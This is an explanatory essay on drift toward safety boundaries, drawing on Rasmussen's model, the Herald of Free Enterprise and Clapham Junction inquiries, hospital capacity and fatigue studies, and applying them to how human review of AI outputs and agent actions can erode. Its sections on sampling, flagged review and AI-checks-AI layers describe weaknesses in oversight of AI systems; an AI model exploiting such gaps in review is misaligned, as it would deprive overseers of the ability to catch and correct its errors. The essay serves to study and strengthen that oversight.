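# Drift toward the boundary of safe operation, and the gradual reduction of human review of AI outputs

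## What drift toward an accident means

In safety science, drift is the gradual movement of an organisation's way of working toward the point where an accident can happen. It occurs through many small changes, most of which save somebody time, money or effort, and the people who make them seldom think they are accepting more danger. Researchers developed the idea largely by studying industrial and transport disasters, including the loss of a British ferry in 1987.

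The Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover on the evening of 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open. It was a roll-on/roll-off ferry, so vehicles drove on at one end and off at the other, across a deck with no internal walls to hold back water. As the ship gathered speed, the sea came in over the bow and spread across the deck, and within minutes the ship capsized just outside the harbour. The accident killed 193 people, according to *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), the British government's page on the case. The formal investigation under Mr Justice Sheen had confirmed 188 deaths when it reported in September 1987.

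The seaman whose job was to close the doors was asleep in his cabin, and many explanations of the capsize stop there. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) traces the causes much further back. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who had spent decades working on industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory, drew the disaster as a tree of causes with the capsize at its root.

Part of the tree concerns the ship's stability. The shipyard added equipment, which made the ship heavier. Haulage firms' routines put excess load on board, and passenger managers let too many people on. The rest concerns how the ship docked and departed. Managers transferred the Herald to the Zeebrugge route, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, so the docking procedure changed. Standing orders, time pressure, the captain's planning and the crew's working patterns then led the crew to rely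 on unsafe rules of thumb. People in different departments and companies made these choices at different times. Rasmussen argues that each of them was trying to keep costs down in their own area, and that none could see how far the safety of their choice depended on everyone else's.

The official inquiry supports much of this. The yard had built the ship for Calais, where a two-level ramp served both vehicle decks. The Zeebrugge ramp had one level and could not always reach the upper deck, so the crew pumped water into tanks at the bow to lower it, and the Herald sailed that evening with its bow still low. Under standing orders, the captain had to assume that the ship was ready for sea unless somebody reported otherwise, and he could not see the doors from the bridge. Managers at Zeebrugge were also pressing crews to leave early.

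Two details of the Herald case fit Rasmussen's account less well. Other sailings by the company had carried too many passengers, but the Herald had only about 459 aboard that evening, well within its limit, so excess numbers can hardly have helped to sink it. The inquiry was also much harsher than Rasmussen about the people in charge. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and managers ashore had refused. Sheen wrote of a "disease of sloppiness" running through the company. Filling the bow tanks was a reasonable way to deal with an awkward ramp, but refusing a cheap warning light is harder to call reasonable.

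Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, partly allow for this. They write that the decisions behind accidents are "usually sound from a local criterion", given the time pressure and short-term incentives on the people who make them. They also discuss the AcciMap, a related kind of diagram that traces an accident up through companies and regulators. Its purpose, they write, is to identify factors that somebody could improve, rather than to give "a truthful representation of facts". The Zeebrugge tree is best read the same way, as an argument about where to look for improvements.

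### Why finding the broken rule explains so little

The older way of explaining accidents treats them as a chain of events. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025), written for radiotherapy clinics, traces this view to the Domino model that Herbert Heinrich proposed in the 1930s. Heinrich pictured five dominoes in a row: a person's social background, a fault in the person, an unsafe act or condition, the accident, and the injury. Removing one stops the rest from falling. Two of the three dominoes before the accident concern the individual, so an investigator using this model will tend to trace the accident to an individual. Rasmussen notes that accident reviews commonly name human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80% of cases.

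Rasmussen's objection starts from the fact that any real job leaves the worker some choice about how and when to do things. Whoever writes the instructions has to settle those choices in advance, and usually imagines the task on its own, while the worker has several tasks going at once and faces conditions the writer never knew about. So rules, he writes, are "never followed to the letter". He points out that civil servants can strike by working to rule, which would be no threat if they normally did so. Field studies found that operators repeatedly modified their instructions even in nuclear control rooms, where procedures are about as tight as they get, and that they had sensible reasons given their workload.

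After an accident, an investigator can easily find someone who broke a rule, because people also broke rules on the days when nothing went wrong. The violation is real and convenient to blame, but it can't by itself explain why the accident happened that day.

The objection has limits. It does not show that all violations are alike. The Herald could not have flooded as it did with its doors shut, so closing them was an important precaution. Chain-of-events thinking also developed beyond the domino model. James Reason's Swiss cheese model of 1990 represents an organisation's safeguards as slices with holes that open, close and shift, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some of the holes are far from the front line, in equipment design, training and staffing, so anyone applying the model to the Herald would soon examine the managers' role.

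Wong and Pawlicki think the model still cannot represent influence that runs in both directions, because it follows a straight line from cause to effect. In their example, a worker acts unsafely because managers wrote a flawed procedure, but the managers wrote it partly because workers had not been reporting unsafe acts.

Rasmussen goes further, arguing that if some extra safety measure had blocked the final error, another error would very likely have released the accident later, because the organisation as a whole had moved to where ordinary variation in someone's work could cause it. In the court reports on Zeebrugge, the Flixborough and Bhopal chemical disasters and the Chernobyl reactor explosion, he sees a "systematic migration" toward the accident under pressure to cut costs. That is a strong claim to rest on four disasters, all chosen after the fact. There is some evidence for it in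 the Herald's case, at least, since the inquiry learned that the company's ships had sailed with open doors before and come home safely.

### The operating point and its margin

A system's operating point is how it actually works at a given moment, relative to its limits of cost, workload and safety. For the Herald, it would include the load, how low the bow sat, the minutes allowed for turnaround in port, and whether anybody checked the doors. The safety boundary is the limit beyond which work cannot continue without an accident or unacceptable harm. On the ferry, that was roughly the combination of low bow, speed and open doors at which the sea reaches the vehicle deck. The margin is the distance between the operating point and the safety boundary.

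A gradient is a steady pressure that makes small changes in one direction more likely than in the other. The timetable at Zeebrugge was one. An early departure pleased the managers that same day, while a walk forward to look at the doors cost minutes and, on nearly every sailing, turned up nothing. Drift is the movement of the operating point toward the safety boundary under pressures like this. (Rasmussen's full model adds two more boundaries, for economic failure and for unacceptable workload.)

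The safety boundary for any one worker shifts with other people's decisions. A ship riding high in the water may survive its crew leaving a door open. If someone else has lowered the bow to meet a loading ramp, the same lapse may sink the ship. Lowering the bow reduces the door crew's margin for error, even though their own work hasn't changed.

The usual protection is defence in depth, which uses several layers so that the failure of one does not by itself cause an accident. The Herald had such layers on paper. A seaman closed the doors, an officer was supposed to check that they were closed, and the captain expected to hear of any problem. But the officer also had to be on the bridge before departure, so the hurry to sail weakened the second layer just when the first failed. A layer can also weaken unnoticed for years, as long as the others hold.

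This can also happen to layers in which one person checks another's work. Rasmussen and Svedung summarise the inquiry into the 1988 Clapham Junction rail crash in London, which followed a wiring fault in the signalling. The safeguard against such faults was an independent wire count, in which a second person checks the wires present against the design. The engineer in charge of testing had not done one for ten or eleven years. He believed the job required only a functional test, which checks whether the equipment works. A departmental instruction on testing had arrived in his in-tray without guidance on how to apply it, and his predecessor had only glanced at his own copy. The engineer would have needed an assistant to do a wire count, because he had to stay by the telephone. Staff still had to sign a certificate stating that they had tested according to the instruction.

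Three signal failures in 1985 had given warning, since they came from wiring faults that a wire count would have caught. The railway responded by giving a regional team the job of raising the standard of testing, but without adequate resources to do it. People stopped doing the wire count, though the summary mentions no decision to abolish it.

### Human review of AI outputs

Here, human review means that a person examines an AI output or proposed action before it takes effect, with the power to correct or stop it. A doctor does this when reading an AI-drafted letter before it goes to the patient. A programmer does it when reading a pull request, a proposed change to a software project, before anyone merges it. A person also does it when answering an approval prompt, in which an AI agent asks permission for its next step. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of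 its own actions, such as running commands or editing files.

A reviewer's power to reject an action matters, and so does the timing of the review. Someone who reads a log of the agent's actions the next morning may learn a lot from it but can't prevent any of them. A reviewer who has to approve whatever arrives is in much the same position as the Clapham staff with their certificate.

Human review is a protective layer because it can catch an AI system's mistake before it takes effect. It is rarely the only layer. Developers test the system beforehand, software projects run automated tests, and the recipient may notice the error. An escaped error is one that passes every check and takes effect.

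Review usually takes one of four forms, which can be compared using invented numbers. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of which contain a serious error. Suppose also that a reviewer catches 90% of the errors in the outputs they read, and that no other check follows.

- Checking every item. The reviewer reads all 1,000 and catches 18 errors, so 2 escape. The work grows in step with the output.
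- Checking a sample. The reviewer reads 100 outputs picked at random, which will contain about 2 of the errors, and about 18 escape. A sample is good for estimating how often the system goes wrong. It does little for the outputs outside it, unless a bad result leads someone to halt the rest.
- Checking only flagged items. A rule or a risk score picks out the outputs that look doubtful. If the flags cover half of the errors, the reviewer catches 9 and 11 escape, 10 of them in outputs that no person ever opened.
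- Letting another AI check first. If the second system removes 16 of the errors and the reviewer still reads everything that is left, fewer than one escapes on average. If the reviewer reads only what the second system passes up to them, the 4 errors that it missed go straight through.

The good result in the last case assumes that the person and the second system tend to miss different things. If the 2 errors the person would have missed anyway are among the 4 that the system missed, then 2 errors still go uncaught and the extra layer adds no protection. Wong and Pawlicki describe the same problem with two human checkers. A clinic can have a second physicist check each radiotherapy plan, but in an overly busy clinic both physicists are short of time and may miss the same critical item.

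An organisation can move from the first of these forms to the others one step at a time, with a decent reason for each step. For example, the reviewers have fallen behind, or last month's sample turned up nothing. Some of those steps will be right. If the AI system's errors have become rarer or less serious, people can review less of its output and keep the same margin. But to do this safely, somebody has to know how many errors escape and how much harm they do, and people who know neither can still find those reasons persuasive. The question is whether human review of AI outputs can shrink to the point of danger, as the wire count at Clapham did, without anyone choosing that outcome.

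## Rasmussen's model of three boundaries and the pressures between them

Figure 3 of Rasmussen's 1997 paper contains most of his explanation of how a safeguard can shrink without anyone choosing it. The open area in the middle represents all the ways people could do a piece of work, and the operating point is somewhere inside it. Three boundaries enclose the area: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the safety boundary, which he labels the "boundary of functionally acceptable performance". Arrows show the directions in which people inside the area are pressured to move.

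### The parts of the drawing

Within the three boundaries, workers use the freedom that rules leave them to carry out what Rasmussen calls an "adaptive search". They try different ways of working and keep those that suit them, judging by workload, cost, the risk of failure and the "joy of exploration".

An organisation that crosses the boundary of economic failure can no longer pay for its operations. Managers feel this boundary most, and they push the operating point away from it with budgets, deadlines and output targets. They keep pushing even when the company is profitable, because its competitors are cutting costs too. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, Rasmussen writes that competition requires "endless adaptation and optimization by management".

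Beyond the boundary of unacceptable workload, staff can't keep up, or they leave. Workers push away from this boundary, along what the diagram labels the "gradient toward least effort". This doesn't necessarily mean laziness, since a nurse who finds a quicker way to fill in charts may spend the time saved on patients. Managers have to create the cost gradient by setting targets, but workers find the effort gradient themselves as they repeat a task and learn which way of doing it is easier.

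The two pressures oppose each other, but together they can reduce the time spent on each job. Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), a blog post on safety models, describes how managers who want more output give people more work, and people push back. Suppose a night crew at a bus garage services 10 buses in 450 minutes, spending 45 minutes on each. The company now wants 12 buses ready by morning, which would take 540 minutes at that pace. Managers resist paying for another mechanic, and the crew resists staying an hour and a half longer. If both hold firm, the crew still has 450 minutes, so each bus gets 37.5. This can happen without anyone arguing for a shorter service, because neither side is defending the 45 minutes.

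On the map, the managers' arrow points away from economic failure and the workers' arrow points away from overwork, so each points toward the other two boundaries. The arrows oppose each other on money and effort, but both also point partly toward the safety boundary, and their effects in that direction add up.

The argument assumes that the time saved had contributed to safety. If the crew had been spending those seven and a half minutes on a form that nobody reads, the buses are as safe as before. A better jack might also save the time without making them less safe. Rasmussen writes in his caption that behaviour will "very likely" move toward the boundary, and he limits this to cases where the gradients are strong. Still, his drawing has no arrow for improvements that make work both cheaper and safer, and these are common enough that anyone using the model should look for them.

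The operating point moves irregularly because conditions change from day to day, people adjust to them, and some people experiment in the hope of doing better. Rasmussen compares this variation to the "Brownian movements" of molecules in a gas. A physicist can predict that a gas will spread from high pressure to low pressure without following any one molecule. Rasmussen wanted to explain accidents in a similar way, by the limits and gradients that shape people's behaviour instead of a list of their acts and errors.

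This variation is useful as well as hazardous. *Visualizing healthcare system variability and resilience*, a study of patients' movements after discharge from a Swedish psychiatric clinic, uses the same three boundaries but treats the room between them as "capacity of manoeuvre", which staff need to meet conflicting goals. A manager who removed all the variation would also remove people's means of coping with a bad day.

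In Rasmussen's account, crossing the safety boundary may lead to an accident if the crossing is irreversible. A driver who enters a bend too fast can sometimes still brake, but the Herald's crew could not recover the ship once the sea was on the vehicle deck.

The remaining labels concern safety campaigns. A campaign for "safety culture" creates a counter-pressure, which Rasmussen draws as an arrow pointing back from the safety boundary. It leads people to place the limit of acceptable work somewhat inside the real one, and this is the perceived boundary. The gap between the perceived boundary and the real one is the "error margin", so a person who slightly oversteps the perceived boundary is still safe. (This is only the last part of the full margin.)

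Rasmussen warned that a safety campaign works only while it continues. Tight budgets and tired staff are constant pressures, so when the campaign ends, the operating point starts to move toward the boundary of safe operation again. He thought it more promising to make the real boundary visible to the people working near it.

### How long a margin lasts

The drawing has no speeds or distances. Brownian motion with drift, a standard model in probability theory, can illustrate them if we reduce the drawing to a single line leading to the safety boundary. All the numbers below are invented.

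Let L be the margin, and let m be the net drift toward the boundary each month, after subtracting any counter-pressure. Let s be the random variation, measured as the standard deviation of one month's random movement. The mean time until the operating point crosses the boundary is then

mean time to crossing = L / m

When the operating point crosses the boundary, it has travelled a net distance of L. The random movements average out to zero, so on average the steady drift of m per month must account for the whole distance, and the mean time to cross is L/m months. With L = 10 and m = 0.5, that is 20 months. A campaign that cuts the drift from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the mean time to 100 months.

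A campaign that cuts the drift by four-fifths therefore makes the margin last five times as long on average, but the operating point still reaches the boundary eventually. Crossing times also vary widely. With s = 1, about half of the systems with a drift of 0.1 would cross within 68 months, and about 6% within the first 20.

Those figures assume that the campaign never stops. If it lasts one year, the operating point moves about 1.2 units in that time instead of 6. It then covers the remaining 8.8 units in another 17.6 months at the old rate of 0.5 units a month. It crosses the boundary after about 30 months in total, so the year-long campaign delays the crossing by less than ten months.

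Now suppose that the counter-pressure is stronger than the gradient, so that the net drift is 0.1 a month away from the boundary. An unlucky run of random movements can still carry the operating point across, but most systems escape. If v is the net drift away from the boundary,

chance of ever crossing = exp(−2vL / s²)

With v = 0.1, L = 10 and s = 1, this is exp(−2 × 0.1 × 10), or about 14%. The chance falls exponentially with the margin because the chances of crossing each part of it multiply. To wander 10 units against the drift, the operating point must first wander 5 and then 5 more. Each half has a 37% chance, so the chance of both is 37% × 37%, or about 14%.

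| Net drift per month (L = 10, s = 1) | Chance of ever crossing | Mean time to crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 toward the boundary | 100% | 20 months |
| 0.1 toward the boundary | 100% | 100 months |
| None | 100% | No finite mean |
| 0.1 away from the boundary | about 14% | 100 months, among those that cross |

In the row for no net drift, a campaign exactly balances the gradient. The average position holds steady, but random variation alone eventually takes the operating point across the boundary. Some systems take so long to cross the boundary that the average time is infinite, so in practice no net drift is far better than a steady drift toward it. No net drift is still much worse than even a slight push away from the boundary.

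When the drift points away from the boundary, the chance of ever crossing it still depends heavily on variation. Doubling s to 2 raises that chance from 14% to about 61%, while doubling the margin to 20 lowers it to about 2%. An organisation whose work becomes more erratic can therefore lose much of its protection even if its average way of working stays the same.

The calculation leaves out a lot. It assumes that the drift and the variation are constant, that the safety boundary is fixed, and that nobody reacts to a near miss. Real organisations do react to near misses, but their reactions don't always help.

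### The hospital that ran out of spare beds

*Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) applied the model to hospitals and put more weight on how the operating point moves. In this version, safety depends on both where the operating point usually is and how far it can jump. A system fairly close to the safety boundary may stay out of trouble because its movements are small, while one that is usually further away may make sudden large movements, any of which could take it into danger.

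The title comes from nuclear power slang. A boiler is manageable when it holds both water and steam. If water fills it completely, it has "gone solid", and its behavior changes abruptly and becomes hard to control. Spare beds play the same role in a hospital as steam does in the boiler. When intensive care is full, the recovery room can keep a patient for a few more hours with little effect on the rest of the hospital. But when every unit is full, a small delay in one place stops work somewhere else.

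Cook and Rasmussen describe a case at a large American hospital. An operation on patient A was nearly over when a nurse called the recovery room and learned that it was full. Patient B was there because intensive care had no free bed. Patient C was in an intensive care bed despite being well enough for an ordinary ward. C needed a ward bed occupied by patient D, who was ready to go home but was waiting for a relative to collect him by car. In effect, patient A could not leave the operating room until D's relative arrived.

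The hospital stayed in this state for about five weeks. Nurses and administrators matched each expected discharge with the expected end of an operation. Senior managers began to take part in moment-to-moment decisions about beds, and the hospital created a new nursing post to manage beds. Some of what staff did in such conditions made things worse. Units overstated how sick their patients were to get more nurses, or reported that a free bed was still being cleaned. A doctor might keep a patient in intensive care longer than necessary to hold the bed for the doctor's next surgical patient. Each of these tricks helped one unit but hid spare capacity from the others, which helped to keep the hospital full.

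The hospital had an incentive to stay full, because this spread its fixed costs over more patients. Cook and Rasmussen blame much of the loss of slack on modern management and information systems, which remove the idle capacity that used to absorb a surge. They quote a "law of stretched systems", which holds that people stretch every system to its capacity and soon use up the room that any improvement creates. In the calculation above, going solid raises s, and it tends to happen when the cost gradient has already used up much of L.

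Another of their cases is closer to drift itself. A surgical team had already anaesthetised a patient when it learned that the intensive care bed it expected to use afterwards would not be free, because the person due to leave it had become sicker. The team cancelled the operation. It had started without a free bed because it had become routine to start when one was expected.

That routine illustrates what Cook and Rasmussen added to the idea of the perceived boundary. They call it the marginal boundary and treat it as a social limit that moves. People regard the risk as acceptable while they stay inside it. If they notice that they have crossed it, they hurry back and describe the episode as a near miss. After a painful and well-publicised accident, the organisation pulls the limit inward in one step. In long quiet periods the limit creeps outward, because the gradients push people a little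 past it and usually nothing happens. Cook and Rasmussen call this "flirting with the margin". After enough uneventful crossings, the organisation regularly works beyond the limit and moves it further out.

The real safety boundary has not moved during this. Cook and Rasmussen point out that only an accident shows unambiguously where it is. People therefore adjust the perceived boundary on much weaker evidence. The same creep can use up the benefit of new technology, as when a hospital buys a computer system that moves the safety boundary outward and then lets its perceived boundary follow.

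They contrast this with what safety researchers call high reliability organisations, and give American commercial aviation and nuclear power as examples of where these occur. People in such organisations keep the perceived boundary fairly stable, keep the movements of the operating point small and largely agree on where that point is. Somebody has often anticipated the accidents that happen there. Elsewhere, managers and staff disagree about how close they are to the boundary, and accidents astonish them.

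David Woods, another safety researcher, uses similar terms for a different model. Surfing Complexity explains that Woods starts from something like an aircraft's flight envelope, the range of speeds and heights within which it flies properly. The envelope has several edges, and crossing any of them can cause an accident. In Rasmussen's model, only crossing the safety boundary leads to an accident, and the pressures generally keep people from reaching the other two boundaries. Woods also differs on how cost pressure does damage. In his model, it makes a system brittle, so the system copes badly as it nears an edge. The full hospital fits both descriptions, because it had drifted toward its limit and had also lost the slack that would have let it handle a late discharge. Someone who looked only for drift might measure how full the beds were and miss how badly the hospital now responded to small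 surprises.

The evidence in *Going solid* is thin. It consists of a few cases, and Cook and Rasmussen report no harm to patients in either of the two described here. They argue that going solid makes accidents more likely and harder to foresee, but acknowledge that there was little research on the subject. Their cases are good evidence that a hospital can lose its buffers and that small events then spread. The claim about accidents is plausible but still needed testing.

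### Simulating the feedback

In 2021 Morrison and Wears published a computer simulation of Rasmussen's model. They used system dynamics, which represents an organisation as a set of quantities that influence one another in loops. A balancing loop counteracts a change, as a thermostat does, while a reinforcing loop amplifies it. Marais and Leveson used the same method in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* to describe flaws in safety culture that recur across organisations, because they thought most accident analysis dealt with events and missed this kind of feedback.

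Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues (2022) built on Morrison and Wears's simulation and explain its structure in *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance*. Morrison and Wears reduced Rasmussen's map to one vertical scale with safety at the top, and merged the workload and economic boundaries into a single efficiency boundary. Pressure for efficiency pushes the operating point down, and pressure for safety pushes it up. The operating point also makes brief dips, called excursions, toward the safety boundary, which lies near the bottom of the scale.

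When a dip passes the perceived boundary without an accident, the near miss alarms people, and safety pressure rises and lifts the operating point, which forms a balancing loop. But the organisation has also learned that it can work at the lower level without an accident, so the perceived boundary moves down. Once the alarm has passed, the operating point is further above the perceived boundary than it would otherwise have been, so people feel less need for caution. The operating point then settles lower, and the next dip can go deeper. This reinforcing loop is how "flirting with the margin" works in the simulation, and because of it a near miss can improve safety for a while and reduce it afterwards.

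The efficiency boundary also moves. If an organisation has been working more cheaply without an accident, managers come to expect at least that level of efficiency and set the next budget accordingly. The boundary shifts down, the pressure for efficiency grows, and the operating point follows.

Morrison and Wears ran the model in a variety of scenarios, and it reproduced the behaviour that Rasmussen had described, including operation at very high risk of catastrophe. This tested whether the theory's conclusion follows from its steps, since a verbal theory can sound convincing even when its conclusion doesn't follow. In the model, the steps do lead to drift, even if nobody wants more danger.

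Nizar and colleagues then extended the model to shipping companies, where managers ashore may not know what crews do at sea. They again separated workload from efficiency, so that greater pressure for efficiency gives the crew more work and the crew takes more shortcuts. They ran two scenarios 100 times each for each of several durations. In one, managers reacted to only some of the crew's excursions because they were unaware of the rest. In the other, managers knew about all of them.

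Over 15 simulated years, the poorly informed companies averaged 13.1 accidents and the well-informed ones averaged 7.8, or 41% fewer. Over a single year the averages were 0.40 and 0.26, and the results varied so much between runs that a single company would learn little from its own record. The accident rate was also higher in the longer runs, at 0.87 a year for the poorly informed companies compared with 0.40 in the one-year runs. This is what one would expect if each company starts with a comfortable margin and takes time to use it up.

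Nizar and colleagues used no data from ships, chose their quantities on theoretical grounds and gave them no units, so the 41% is not an estimate of what better information would do for a real shipping company. They also assumed that managers who know about shortcuts respond by adjusting the pressure, which makes it unsurprising that knowing more helped. Real managers may not respond, as when the Herald's managers refused the warning light.

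A simulation can show that a set of assumptions is enough to produce a pattern, and which assumptions matter most, but not that a real organisation works that way. Accidents might also become more frequent because equipment is ageing or traffic has grown, with no change in anybody's standards. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to measure the operating point and the perceived boundary over time. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, notes that the original diagram doesn't specify which variables to record, in what units, or where a measurable boundary would be, and proposes one way to specify these for running software.

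### The same parts in a team that reviews AI outputs

For a team that reviews AI outputs, the economic boundary is where checking costs more than the organisation will pay, the workload boundary is where reviewers can't clear the queue, and the safety boundary is where escaped errors do unacceptable harm. Managers ask for more approved outputs per reviewer, reviewers look for quicker ways to read, and the care they take varies from day to day. An audit or a reminder to read everything counters these pressures for a while. The perceived boundary is whatever the team regards as enough checking, perhaps two minutes an item. If reviewers skim a backlog one busy week and nobody complains, they have flirted with the margin, and one minute may start to seem enough. A team with no spare time has gone solid, so one absent reviewer can disrupt everyone's checking. A new version of the AI system may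 also make different mistakes, which moves the safety boundary while the reviewers carry on as before.

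## The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off in a single check

Rasmussen's map shows a team's way of working as one point, which moves because individuals decide how carefully to do each task. Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist who has worked in nuclear power, aviation and healthcare, studied those decisions. His book *The ETTO Principle* (2009) is named after the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, or ETTO.

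In lecture slides with the same title, Hollnagel (2013) says that in everyday work, people and organisations practically always trade the time and effort they spend preparing an activity against the time, effort and materials they spend doing it. They favour efficiency when output comes first, and thoroughness when safety and quality do. He concludes that nobody can maximise both at once, and that no activity is likely to succeed without a minimum of each.

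Hollnagel uses "preparing" broadly, to include recognising the situation and choosing what to do. For someone who reviews AI outputs, then, reading the item is the preparation and approving it is the act.

In *Understanding and using the ETTO principle*, Hounsgaard (2018) gives working definitions of thoroughness and efficiency. Thorough people act only when they are confident that the conditions are right for the action to achieve its purpose without unwanted harm. Efficient people do just enough to get a result that is "good enough to be accepted". By this definition, a reviewer who approves everything in seconds is efficient as long as nobody sends the work back.

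The claim that nobody can maximise both efficiency and thoroughness holds when the time and method are fixed. A better tool can make a check both faster and more reliable, like the better jack in the bus garage, but people still have to decide how to use the time it saves.

### The rules people use to skip a check

Hollnagel collected the phrases people say, aloud or to themselves, when they choose the quicker way. Hounsgaard lists 17 that concern work. They fall roughly into four groups, based on what the person is relying on.

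| What the person relies on | Typical rules |
|---|---|
| How the item looks | It looks fine; it isn't really important; it's good enough for now; it looks like a Y, so it probably is one |
| Past experience | It's normally OK, so there is no need to check; it normally works; we always do it this way here |
| Other people | Someone else will check it later; someone has already checked it; I won't mention it if you don't; you're the expert, so you decide |
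| A shortage of time, money or knowledge | This way is much quicker; there's no time now; we mustn't use too much of X; I can't remember how to do it; we must get this done; it has to be ready in time |

Most of these rules are true most of the time, which is why people keep using them. The rules about other people are the riskiest for a system that depends on several checks, because each person can apply them to all the others.

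Hounsgaard describes a Danish case in which a general practitioner, a hospital and a spine centre each limited what they checked or reported. The general practitioner was supposed to read the full report of each CT scan, but read only the heading to save time for other patients. He expected the heading to mention everything that needed action. The hospital's agreed procedure was to include only the main finding there, the one relevant to the suspicion of cancer, and leave out any incidental findings. Physicians at the spine centre were then supposed to look at the scan before admission, but normally looked only at the referral and the patient's age. They had a target of assessing every referral the same day, and both the hospital and the general practitioner had already checked. Each of the three had an explanation that most colleagues would accept, yet an unexpected finding could get past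 all of them. Hounsgaard presents this as a risk in the workflow, not as an account of an actual accident.

Hollnagel lists versions for organisations: meeting production targets, cutting unnecessary cost, reducing redundancy, negative reporting and the double bind. Gareth Lock explains the last two for scuba divers in The Human Diver's *Being Efficient?* (2022). Under negative reporting, people report only problems, so managers take silence to mean that all is well, as the Herald's captain had to. Silence may also mean that staff are afraid to speak or that the reporting system is too awkward to use. In a double bind, the official policy puts safety first, but everyone understands that production comes first when the two conflict.

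Reducing redundancy often means removing a second checker who rarely finds anything. This can interact badly with the individual rules, because a first checker who isn't told about the change may go on thinking "someone else will check it later" after the second checker is gone.

### The same shortcut on good days and bad ones

One of Hollnagel's cases comes from Herbert Heinrich, who proposed the domino model. In 1931 Heinrich described a circular-saw operator who lost his thumb because he pushed a board past the blade with his fingers instead of the push stick his employer had provided and told him to use. The operator said he had always worked this way and had never been hurt. He had done it about twenty times a day for three months, or more than 1,500 times.

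Using the stick adds three steps to a job that otherwise has four, by Hollnagel's count. The violation can't explain the accident by itself, because the operator had committed it on every earlier cut, and Rasmussen argues similarly about broken rules. Hollnagel concludes that successes and failures come from the same process, and that people call a shortcut an error only once they know how it turned out. He writes that such a trade-off is "never wrong in itself", and that other people expect a worker to be both efficient and thorough, or rather "to be thorough, when with hindsight it was wrong to be efficient".

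He also gives the example of air traffic controllers guiding arrivals into Frankfurt, who sometimes drop words such as "identified" and "cleared" from a standard radio call, cutting it from about 4.7 seconds to 3.0. At peak times they handle 50 arrivals an hour with about 14 calls each. Saving even one second per call therefore frees roughly 11 minutes an hour, which a supervisor who insisted on the full wording would have to find elsewhere.

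The argument is weaker for another case from the book, which Patient Safety Solutions' review *ETTO's* (2009) retells. A farmer began chemotherapy for stomach cancer. The final pathology report, which apparently arrived before the treatment started, showed that he had a lymphoma, which needs different drugs. Nobody noticed, and he died after five months of the wrong treatment. The oncologist had first seen him on a day with 35 other patients and was about to leave for a two-week conference. The farmer wanted to start early so that he would be ready for haymaking. The report gave the oncologist's diagnosis in large type on the front page and the correct one in small type on the second.

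These pressures make the mistake understandable, but a doctor already knows that chemotherapy is dangerous and that reading a report to the end takes a few minutes. People can judge a shortcut beforehand by comparing the time it saves with the chance and severity of harm. By that standard, the clipped radio calls may be reasonable, while skipping the push stick seems unreasonable even before anyone is hurt. Hollnagel is right that the outcome is a poor guide to whether a decision was sensible, but a shortcut can still be wrong before it fails.

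### Checking under load and fatigue

If Hollnagel's account of everyday work is correct, people will check less carefully when they are tired or short of time. Researchers have measured this in hospitals, restaurant inspections and radiology.

Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, studied hand-cleaning by 4,157 caregivers in 35 American hospitals, using records of more than 13.7 million occasions when they should have cleaned their hands. Electronic badges, and sensors on the soap and sanitiser dispensers, recorded whether they did so as they entered and left a patient's room. The staff knew about the monitoring, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Taking a Break Could Mean Life or Death*.

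Hand-cleaning compliance fell by an estimated 8.7 percentage points from the start to the end of a typical 12-hour shift. It fell further when the work was more intense and rose again after longer breaks between shifts. AHRQ PSNet's *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015), a summary by a US health agency, gives the averages as about 43% in the first hour and 35% in the last, a relative drop of roughly a fifth. But people were already skipping more than half of their hand cleaning in the first hour, when fatigue from that shift can hardly have been the reason.

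Dai and colleagues also estimated that the decline could cause 600,000 extra infections a year in the United States. This figure is much less reliable. They took the link between hand cleaning and infections from a study of Swiss hospitals published in 2000 and applied it to every registered American hospital, according to Newswise's *Hospital Workers Wash Hands Less Frequently Toward End of Shift*.

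Hand cleaning is a secondary task that competes with treating the patient, and Dai suggests that tired staff put their main work first. Programmers who review AI-written code while also writing their own may be in a similar position. Food-safety inspectors are different, because checking is their main work.

*Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017) analysed 12,017 inspections of 3,399 restaurants and other food businesses by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey. It compared the same inspector's findings at the same business on different visits, to rule out effects from some inspectors always being stricter or some kitchens always being dirtier. The *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, which accompanies the later published version, reports that inspectors cited 3.73% fewer violations for each hour they had already spent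 inspecting that day, which compounds to about 14% after four hours. They also cited 5.0% fewer when a visit risked running past their usual finishing time.

Ibanez and Toffel found no sign that inspectors were saving the cleaner kitchens for last. Businesses whose inspections were at risk of running late had averaged 3.1 violations at their previous inspection, compared with 2.3 for the others. The researchers assume that inspectors sometimes miss violations but never cite ones that aren't there. If fresh inspectors are sometimes too strict, part of the decline is harmless.

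The supplement separates the effect of tiredness from that of wanting to go home. As the day went on, inspectors made shorter visits and also found fewer violations per hour. When a visit was likely to run late, they shortened it by about 4% but found violations at about the same rate. Citations for less serious violations, such as improper use of gloves, fell by about 6% on these visits, but Ibanez and Toffel found no evidence of an effect on critical violations, which lead more directly to illness. It seems that inspectors who wanted to finish on time were less thorough where it mattered least. Tiredness reduced citations of both kinds, although the evidence for critical violations was weaker.

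Pressure can also make inspectors more thorough. After visiting a business that had become noticeably worse since its last inspection, inspectors cited about 8% more violations at the next, unrelated business. The published paper, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, gives a headline estimate of 11% more violations detected, but this assumes doubling such carry-over effects as well as removing the scheduling effects. In the 2017 version, removing the effect of earlier inspections that day would add only 3.1%, and removing the end-of-shift effect would add 1.4%. These losses are modest, for a check done by professional inspectors who record each result in writing.

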